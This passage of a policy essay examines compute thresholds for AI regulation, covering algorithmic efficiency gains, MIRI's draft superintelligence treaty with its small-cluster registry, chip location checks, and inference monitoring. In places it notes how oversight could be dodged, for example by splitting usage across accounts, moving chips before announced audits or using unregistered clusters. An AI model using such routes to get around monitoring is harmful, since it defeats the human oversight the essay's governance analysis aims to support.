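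Lower estimates are still cited. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, quotes a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's essay settles on 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though its author admits that his guess could easily change. At 10x a year, the threshold falls a hundredfold in two years. The same fall would take 14 months at 50x and more than six and a half years at 2x.

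Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training vary too widely to write into a law. But nearly all of them imply that a threshold tied to a fixed capability would need a large cut within a few years of its adoption.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Better algorithms may help developers with more compute more than those with less. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training language models of several sizes using the transformer, the design behind current models, and the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM for the same performance at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 x 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 FLOP gives the transformer an advantage of more than 20,000 times.

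Most of that advantage came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Other improvements added little. On this account, some of what looks like steady invention comes from a few old ideas that yield larger gains as developers scale up. For training runs of 10^23 FLOP, the rate of improvement is a factor of 2.23 a year.

If later advances follow the same pattern, the drift formula overstates how quickly the training threshold will come within reach of small clusters. New methods would help smaller runs less, so the threshold would fall more slowly the lower it got. Large developers would gain the most from each advance.

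However, the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They also excluded improvements made after pre-training, and the figure for the effect of better data came from other people's estimates. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data accounts for much of the recent progress, because models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. Small developers can also benefit from well-chosen data.

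Finding new methods may also take a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A small group is therefore less likely to discover the next one, but once an advance is public, the group can copy it without repeating the research.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

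In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Developers usually report only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a distilled copy would take about 3 x 10^23 FLOP. About 100 H100s could do that in three months, and the total is far below the main thresholds in Europe and the United States. Modern models may not compress as well as DistilBERT did, but the example shows that a model can be much more capable than its FLOP count suggests.

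Distillation mostly spreads capabilities that somebody has already reached, and this limit helps regulators. A developer needs a strong model to learn from, and the first such model will normally have come from a large training run that a threshold could catch. Its owner can also restrict who uses it and how. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. But once a developer publishes a strong model's weights, anyone with enough chips can distill it.

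The two main estimates differ in whether they include distilled models. Ho and colleagues dropped models they believed to be distilled, because they wanted to isolate the effect of compute in a single training run. Scher kept them, reasoning that developers will continue to use existing models to build new ones. His choice is better suited to setting a threshold, because a regulator wants to know when a capability will take little compute to train, and distillation is one of the main ways to reduce that compute.

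Fine-tuning and other work after pre-training add to the gap. At g = 6, the five- to twentyfold gain mentioned earlier equals 11 to 20 months of drift. Estimates of g that use finished models already include some of this gain, so the two shouldn't be added together. Lennart Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (April 2024) proposes setting the threshold with a margin for these gains. If a government fears what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do without any refinement, the margin would put the threshold between 5 x 10^24 and 2 x 10^25. Heim would not count the fine-tuning itself, because customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and each version would need a new report. He doubts that refinement can make up for several generations of growth in compute. But a margin can cover only the techniques that regulators know about or expect, and people can keep improving a published model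 for years.

### Why a threshold might have to rise

Better methods also let the largest developers do more with the compute they have. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and they call the falling cost of any given capability the access effect. In their example, a large developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability, X. By the time a mid-sized company can afford X, the large developer has moved on to Y, which is more dangerous. Eventually an individual can reach X as well, but the newest capabilities still appear first in the largest runs.

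For a government that mainly worries about the newest capabilities, the threshold should therefore rise. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. A threshold that kept pace would be T0 x 4^t and would go from 10^26 to 10^28 in about 3.3 years. After two years it would be 1.6 x 10^27, nearly 600 times as high as a threshold that followed a fixed capability at g = 6, which would have dropped to 2.8 x 10^24.

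A fixed threshold would still cover frontier models, but it would also cover a growing number of ordinary ones. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model known to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If every developer increased its training compute fourfold a year, any developer whose largest run was within a factor of 16 of the threshold would cross it within two years. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than the rest, so the others would probably take longer, but the number of models covered would still grow. Forecasts of that number strengthen the case for raising the threshold, because each additional model means more paperwork for its developer and more files for the regulator to read. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

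The performance effect protects people only if being ahead helps the defenders. Pilz and colleagues think it might in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find and fix a vulnerability before a weaker one exploits it. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a slightly worse one designed. They also allow for performance ceilings. Once a task is nearly solved, as reading handwritten digits was by the early 2000s, further progress gives the leaders little and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous tasks, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, may have such a ceiling.

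In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the discovery of a capability and its spread a critical period that governments should use to prepare. The drift formula gives a rough idea of its length. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute has to wait until the compute needed has fallen a hundredfold. On the estimates in the table, that takes between one and four years, or less if the developer buys more chips in the meantime. DNA synthesis companies might be able to improve how they screen orders in that time, but developing and stockpiling new vaccines would be harder.

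### Whether any fixed number can work

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too unstable for any fixed threshold to identify dangerous models. The estimates of g largely support her. Researchers disagree by more than a factor of ten about how fast the compute needed for a capability is falling, and distillation can almost immediately give a model abilities that its own training compute would not predict.

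Heim's article responds that a filter doesn't have to measure risk. A large FLOP count shows that a lot of work went into a model, which is reason enough to look at it more closely. Tests of the model would then determine what its developer has to do. Some laws similarly treat vehicles above 3.5 tons differently from lighter ones, although weight is only a rough guide to how dangerous a vehicle is.

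This works well for harmless models above the threshold, since the tests can clear them at a modest cost. It works less well for dangerous models below it, because the filter never sends them for testing. A crude filter is acceptable if it sends too many models for testing, but it fails if it misses the ones it was meant to find. As g accumulates, a fixed threshold misses more of them. Given Hooker's objection, a government can still use compute as a filter, but it has to keep updating the threshold.

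The consequences of missing a model depend on what the threshold triggers. If developers who cross it only have to notify an official, a missed model leaves that official less informed. Some proposals would instead ban training above the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop all training runs above a set size. No later test would correct the mistake if a run were wrongly stopped or wrongly allowed, so the threshold itself has to be about right.

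### A fixed danger or the current frontier

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods will make any fixed threshold out of date. They propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the threshold to match. Nobody would have to predict g, but the panel could act only after somebody had trained the more efficient model. The panel would also need accurate compute figures. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200, partly because the public database he used had wrong entries for a couple of models.

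An automatic adjustment would be quicker. Some researchers favor "effective compute", which multiplies a run's FLOP by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. At g = 6, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after that date would count as 3.6 x 10^25. With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50, the same run would count as anything from 4 x 10^24 to 2.5 x 10^27, which could be well below a threshold of 10^26 or far above it. Heim also points out that regulators would have to agree on a performance measure, that they could often calculate the figure only after training, and that publishing it could reveal a company's technical secrets. He prefers plain FLOP with regular reviews.

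Heim also argues that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because a capability can become less dangerous as people learn to defend against it. Suppose defenses improve enough each year that a society can tolerate models that would take d times as much compute to train if algorithms stayed the same. The threshold then becomes T0 x (d/g)^t, which falls when d is smaller than g and rises when d is larger. Nobody has measured d, and it surely differs from one danger to another. It might be high for hacking, where software companies can send out a fix overnight, and low for engineered diseases.

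Whether a threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to keep a particular ability away from people who would misuse it needs a falling threshold unless defenses keep up, and on most estimates that threshold would reach clusters of a few hundred chips within a few years. If the law is instead meant to let officials examine the most capable models early, the threshold can rise with the frontier and cover only a handful of developers indefinitely.

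Lawmakers have not always chosen between these aims. Amendments to the EU's threshold are supposed to make it "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it as the frontier advances. But one of the listed reasons for a change is better algorithms, which suggests lowering it to keep covering a fixed capability. A government that wanted both would need two thresholds, one that rises and one that falls. The 2023 US order did something similar by setting a separate, lower threshold for biological models, but it had no formula for changing either threshold.

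## Why checking a high limit means watching smaller clusters

Monitoring may have to cover smaller clusters even if nobody lowers the threshold, because a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Suppose a government requires a license for runs above 10^26 FLOP but looks only at clusters big enough to finish one in three months. It will miss a developer who takes a year on a smaller cluster. To enforce the limit, it has to know about clusters well below the size such a run normally uses.

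### How long a small cluster needs

The time a cluster takes to reach a limit is

time = limit / (number of chips x speed of each chip x utilization)

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, applies this to 16 H100s and a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes 50% utilization and training with 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is about 1.98 x 10^15 operations per second:

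10^24 / (16 x 1.98 x 10^15 x 0.5) = about 63 million seconds, or 730 days

With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, as in the earlier chip counts, the same cluster would need about 1,827 days, or five years. A government should plan for the shorter time because developers can choose the faster format.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest cluster that can reach a limit within a given time. In each range below, the lower number is based on 8-bit training at 50% utilization and the higher on 16-bit training at 40%.

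| Limit on a run (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13,000–32,000 | 3,200–8,000 | 1,600–4,000 |
| 10^25 | 1,300–3,200 | 320–800 | 160–400 |
| 10^24 | 130–320 | 32–80 | 16–40 |

The smallest cluster a government has to monitor depends on how long it thinks a developer would spend on a training run. The 2023 US order's cluster threshold, about 100,000 H100s, was roughly 60 times what a developer would need to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two years. Few developers would choose a two-year run while methods are improving, because they could start later and use less compute. But a developer evading a ban may have no faster option. Developers can also spread training over several sites, so a government may have to track clusters that are too small to matter individually.

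### MIRI's draft agreement

The most complete design based on this logic is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which MIRI published in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until somebody can do it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, for models that already existed when it took effect, further training above 10^23 FLOP.

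For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code and data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, which it would update at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, and broken chips would count until officials certified their destruction. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data center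 and use them remotely.

Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembled a larger cluster from loose chips. A ban on runs that would normally take a few hundred H100s therefore leads to a register of clusters above 16 and some monitoring of people who buy as few as two.

#### Why the training limits are so low

A training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It is also slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025. MIRI reasons that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so the limit should be well below any amount that might be enough. It also wants a margin in case training methods improve in the year or two before a treaty could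 take effect.

Officials would also test models trained above the lower threshold of 10^22 to find out whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute, and would revise the ban if they were. They would check that each run used only approved methods. Even if every developer obeyed the ban, officials would have to examine smaller runs to learn whether its compute limit was set at the right level.

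The treaty could not reliably enforce this lower threshold by registering clusters, because an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Governments would have to register any hardware faster than about a sixth of one H100 to extend that time to two years. MIRI accepts this gap because it most wants to prevent secret runs above 10^24 FLOP.

#### The dispute over 16 chips

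Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because that many would need two years to reach the banned level and very few individuals own that many. They also thought a lower number would be even harder to enforce, though they say it might have to drop to 8. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and that it did not give practicality much weight.

Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Satellite images and electricity records help mainly with the largest sites. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, governments would depend more on owners' reports, interviews, sting operations and monitoring of the black market, which means investigating people who might have bought the chips.

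The draft's text gives governments 120 days to register every covered cluster, but under the schedule in an appendix, the smallest are expected to take two years. On that schedule, officials would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its group could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, but larger ones would finish sooner. A cluster of 90 H100s would need about 130 days for such a run and could stay unregistered for two years.

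One critic argued that a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. By his calculation, they would take almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 x 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. He suggested allowing about 64, which would still need some 50 years even if methods became ten times more efficient. MIRI's team replied that most of the disagreement came from the training limit, which they set 500 times lower than the runs he had in mind. The formula determines the cluster size from the training limit and how long a government wants it to take to break that limit. Anyone who finds 16 too intrusive therefore has to accept a higher training limit or a faster violation.

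A commenter on MIRI's explanation raised the opposite worry, that even a very low limit might not be enough. If someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about a day, enforcement would be hopeless. He concluded that a plan should rely only on what governments can enforce.

MIRI proposes restricting research to deal with falling compute needs. If methods improved threefold a year, the cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate and would drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty would instead restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, and governments would check compliance through interviews, informants and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands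 of people have the skills to do this research, and governments would monitor those people more closely rather than monitoring the owners of ordinary computers.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry records who holds each chip and where it is. Governments can most easily start one at the factory, because few companies make advanced chips. Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

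Officials also need a way to check that a chip is where the registry lists it. They can visit, or use a location check in which a trusted server at a known site sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless somebody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip.

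A location check of this kind can help show that a chip has left an approved country. It is too coarse to show whether two servers are in the same building, and it does not show what they are computing. Location checks can therefore support a registry, but they cannot enforce a limit on cluster size.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require such a mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in 2026, and the Senate added a version to its annual defense bill, Mondaq reports. In November the Trump administration had still not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defense bill, Eastland reports in *US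 Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The department would choose the mechanism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by US companies that control their own chips, and location checks by a trusted server, and lets the department approve others. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version that the House committee passed in March 2026 for giving the department a year to act and for calling for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

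The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said the company's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can report the chips' location for US government audits. That makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for cooperative customers.

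The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location checks could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the bill does not call for remote control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. But the clause limits only what the law requires, and a badly designed location check could still introduce a weakness.

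The bill has no cluster threshold. It would apply to any covered chip that a company exports, whether the buyer has eight or 80,000. The rule is broad but would collect little information, because the government would learn where a chip is and nothing about its use. That would remain true only if lawmakers limited the rule to location. An amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) proposed in June would have had the department look for ways to verify whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, and detecting illegal access would require finding out who was using the chip.

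### Why uncertainty leads to demands for inspection

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation.

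The article predicts the same problem with limits on AI training. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for a list of the chips, the network traffic and details of the training, which could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and how its best laboratories work. The inspected country will want to withhold some of this information. That leaves doubt about whether it is complying, which domestic opponents of the agreement can cite to demand more inspection. Better analytical software only partly helps, because a program that can spot a hidden run can also extract secrets from routine reports.

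This argument is especially strong for small clusters. If intelligence agencies can find 10,000 chips but not 1,000, critics can always ask what the other side is doing with the clusters nobody has found. Lowering the threshold does not answer them, because they can always ask about still smaller clusters, which are even harder to find.

But the two governments never agreed on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed later in 1963 did not ban underground tests. Uncertainty led to a narrower ban rather than more inspection. Governments could likewise limit only training runs that need clusters they can find. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for working within the limits of verification, but they would apply that lesson only to the order in which governments register clusters. Their belief that a single successful violation anywhere could kill everyone rules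 out exempting small clusters permanently.

### Warning instead of a ban

A less ambitious agreement could leave small clusters unmonitored. War on the Rocks describes a deal in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size before starting it, while both continued to develop AI. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested cheating. The article calls this reciprocal warning and describes it as a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but one that could still make surprises less damaging.

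A warning agreement needs less assurance than MIRI's treaty because a missed run does less damage. Under MIRI's treaty, one hidden run might produce the system that the ban was meant to prevent. Under a warning agreement, a country still developing its own model would learn of a rival's later than it should have.

Slow runs also matter less, because a model that spends two years training on a small cluster will probably be behind the frontier when it is finished and is unlikely to give its owner a sudden lead. The two governments could therefore concentrate on clusters that can finish quickly. Reaching a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes a cluster of 13,000 to 32,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers down to about 10,000 H100s, so each country could check much of this from outside. To catch runs lasting a year as well, the governments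 would have to find clusters of 3,200 to 8,000 H100s, which agencies are less certain to detect.

A warning agreement would do little about a small group seeking a dangerous capability that the leading developers already have, since a slow run on a few hundred chips might be enough to develop it. The agreement also depends on both governments wanting to be warned. War on the Rocks points out that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to take part, and the leader's runs are the ones its rival most needs to know about.

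## How monitoring extends from training to inference

Most of the thresholds discussed so far apply to training, and a government could in principle enforce them without looking at how people use finished models. But a model can become more capable by computing for longer when it answers, so its training compute no longer determines what it can do. And if somebody does train a dangerous model, a government that wants to prevent misuse has to monitor the sites where it runs, which may be much smaller and more numerous than the sites that could have trained it.

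The law has barely addressed either problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, found that the compute thresholds in the EU's act and the 2023 US order attached no duty to inference. The US rule on rented chips that followed in November is an exception, because it limits a customer's capacity whatever the chips are used for.

### How a model gains capability while answering

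Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference scaling means spending more compute on each answer, usually by generating more tokens. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or attempt the same question many times so the user can pick the best result.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the strategy of regulating models by training compute. He cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training would. His rule of thumb, rewritten as a formula, is

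effective training compute = actual training compute x (increase in inference compute)^0.7

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose inference compute rises 10,000-fold, this gives about 6 x 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The estimates he cites give results from 10^26 to 10^28. Even the lowest is ten times the EU's threshold, although the model's training compute was only a tenth of the threshold.

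The formula stops working when extra compute stops helping, often after an increase of a few factors of ten. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. But developers keep raising this limit, and OpenAI has shown its o3 model benefiting from 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used. The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where a model or its user can check an answer, and in tasks with many steps. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the returns as roughly logarithmic, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute again.

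Someone with one hard question can afford to use 10,000 times as much compute on the answer, although doing so for millions of users would be expensive. Many current models use only part of their weights, known as the active parameters, for each token, and each active parameter takes about 2 FLOP per token. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, or 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A 10,000-fold increase brings this to 10 million tokens and 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilization could do in about 42 minutes. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, and a large model needs several chips just to hold its weights, but the job would still take hours rather than months.

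### Evidence from reasoning models

It is hard for people outside the companies to measure how much recent progress has come from longer answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length, with the earlier model that he assumes it was built from. He estimated how much better the newer model would have done than the older one if it had used no more tokens. He credited that improvement to better training and the rest to longer reasoning.

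| Benchmark | Gain with the same number of tokens (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the newer model's reasoning was up to 30 times as long as the older model's.

Ord's comparison is weak evidence for a general claim. It covers one pair of models, both now old, and Ord accepts that his straight trend line partly explains the 92%. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier used the same data to suggest that about half the gain came from longer reasoning. The effects of longer reasoning and extra training are also hard to separate, because the extra training taught the model to use long reasoning. Ansari calls inference the dominant source of new capability at the frontier, which is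 a stronger claim than Ord's comparison can support.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes how Ord separates inference scaling from improvements in the model. A model that takes on longer jobs will use more tokens, just as a person would need more hours. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the model's cost has risen as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. If a new model does better at the same fraction, the model itself has improved. The distinction matters for regulation because an improvement in the model comes from its development, where a training threshold is more likely to catch it.

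Lawmakers could respond to inference scaling without monitoring inference. Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. The duties would stay with developers, but many more developers would be covered. Lawmakers could instead count inference compute as well as training compute. Ord sees a serious problem with this, because training thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas crossing a combined threshold would depend on how each customer used the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds the practical difficulty that developers rarely publish how much compute their models use per answer, and various techniques can reduce that amount without making the model worse.

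Inference scaling also reduces some dangers. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model, and a thief who steals the weights still has to pay to run them. But Ord's later version of his argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), adds an exception for people who need only a few tasks done very well, such as finding out how to make a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling makes more models good enough for them, and they don't need many chips.

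### Barnett's case for stopping at training

Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models because they probably couldn't contain one afterwards. He writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, while a single cluster of only a few can run the trained model.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. Someone might also extract the weights from supposedly secure hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

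To contain such a model, a government would therefore have to watch every cluster that could run it. Barnett suggests that monitors could either look for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons or automating AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Both methods would mean moving even small clusters into monitored data centers. He concludes that containment may be prohibitively difficult, and that it would be "far less costly" not to train the model.

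An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, or two standard servers of eight. MIRI's draft treaty, on which Barnett bases his plan, would register only clusters of more than 16 H100s, so two servers that could run one of today's largest open models would not have to be registered. Storing the weights in a more compact format would reduce the number of chips needed.

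Barnett's plan would leave the use of existing models alone, since he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. Strict control of training would let everyone else use AI unwatched, but only until a developer somewhere trained a model that counts as dangerous. Barnett would then want inference monitoring, even if the developer never released the model, and surveillance to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. His definition of a dangerous model includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor and models that somebody could modify to do harm, so a government using it might start monitoring inference well before any model could cause a catastrophe directly.

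Barnett mainly compares the burdens of enforcement. Prevention also blocks useful models and research. He thinks the risks of continued development probably outweigh these immediate losses, but a reader who expects less danger could agree that training is easier to police and still reject the ban.

The argument also assumes that a government needs near-certainty. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less assurance. A government that aims only to make misuse rare could start with the companies that run models for the most people.

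### Why volume does not identify a dangerous user

The obvious way to keep inference monitoring narrow would be to copy the approach used for training, with a high limit that leaves everyone below it alone. Consider a heavy user who goes through a million tokens a day, the equivalent of several novels, on the model with 50 billion active parameters:

10^11 FLOP per token x 10^6 tokens = 10^17 FLOP a day

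This user would need about 2,700 years to reach 10^23 FLOP, which four servers can reach in 90 days of training. A customer renting 760 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule, could do a day of this user's computing in about a third of a second.

A million users at this rate would together use 10^23 FLOP a day. The provider can easily see this total but cannot tell from it which customer is dangerous.

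A lower limit wouldn't help much, because dangerous requests can be short. Instructions for making a pathogen might fill a few thousand tokens, about the length of a tenancy agreement. The heavy user gets through 10,000 times as many in ten days. The highest-volume customers would probably be software companies and other businesses with a lot of routine work.

Volume is more informative when the harm depends on quantity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives examples such as cyberattacks run through many copies of a model at once and disinformation tailored to large numbers of people. A provider could reasonably ask a customer to explain a sudden hundredfold increase in use. But the customer could avoid the question by splitting the work among many accounts, a threat Ansari includes in his analysis. He also warns that better algorithms would make a limit on volume outdated,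 as they do training thresholds.

If officials want to find the person asking about pathogens, they therefore have to know something about the work itself.

### From metering to reading content

Metering records how much computing a customer uses, as a telephone bill records the length of calls, while reading content is more like listening to the calls. Intermediate kinds of monitoring can reveal whether chips are training a model or which model they are running.

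Ansari rates twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference by how close they are to practical use. He finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but stresses that this doesn't make them reliable enough for enforcement. The ratings are largely his own judgment. A second reviewer checked seven of them, agreed on five and was slightly more cautious about the other two.

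| What a monitor observes | What it can show | How ready the methods are | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip or token use | Who uses how much | In commercial use | The purpose of the work |
| Training or inference | Whether someone may be building a new model | Early prototypes | Misuse of a finished model |
| Which model is running | Whether the model is an approved one | About 2–3 years for secure hardware, 5–10 for mathematical proofs | Misuse of an approved model |
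| What users ask and receive | Whether a request looks dangerous | Filters and logs in commercial use | Disguised requests and models run elsewhere |

#### Use and type of work

Metering is the easiest part of monitoring inference because companies already do it to bill their customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report the tokens used in each request and can count reasoning tokens separately. A provider can therefore see when a customer is using inference scaling without reading the prompt.

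Distinguishing training from inference is harder. Barnett wants governments to fund methods that could tell the two apart without exposing everything on the chips. He says these methods have to develop from prototypes into systems that can withstand attack by a state. He expects governments that don't trust the methods to demand full visibility into the work or, as a last resort, to have the chips switched off.

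The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The program searched through many possible moves to play better than its network could alone, and DeepMind then trained the network to match the results of that search. After three days of repeating this process, the program beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. A developer that did something similar with a language model would spend much of its compute generating answers. A monitor might record that compute as inference even though the developer was using it to build a more capable model.

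Ansari also considers identifying the type of work by which parts of a model are active. Some models route each token to specialized components, and a record of the components used could suggest whether a customer is writing code or looking up facts. Providers' systems generate this record but don't show it to customers. He thinks a regulator could have it within two or three years. It would reveal less than the customer's text, but would probably be too coarse to distinguish vaccine research from work on a weapon.

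#### Which model is running

Some chips have a sealed area that can run a program and issue a signed statement of what it is running. A provider could use this to show that an approved model produced an answer, without revealing the question. The hardware is available, but Ansari finds that the main providers don't offer this check with their ordinary AI services. Mathematical proofs could do the same while keeping both the weights and the conversation secret, but producing them for the largest models still takes far too much computing.

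These checks could support a list of approved models like the one Barnett describes while keeping conversations private. They are enough only if nobody can do serious harm with the models on the list. If a government approves a model that can help with both medicine and weapons, knowing that a customer is running it tells the government little about which purpose the customer is using it for.

#### What people ask

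The four providers already offer or operate filters that block prohibited material, and some keep records. According to Ansari, Google's cloud service logs prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with exceptions for approved customers. Google's rule depends on the model and has no minimum volume, so it applies even to a customer who asks one question.

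These are companies' own practices, and official monitoring would be a larger step. Ansari considers it closer in law to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether European and American privacy law would allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement needs. He also doubts that people who support oversight of training would automatically accept monitoring of individual queries.

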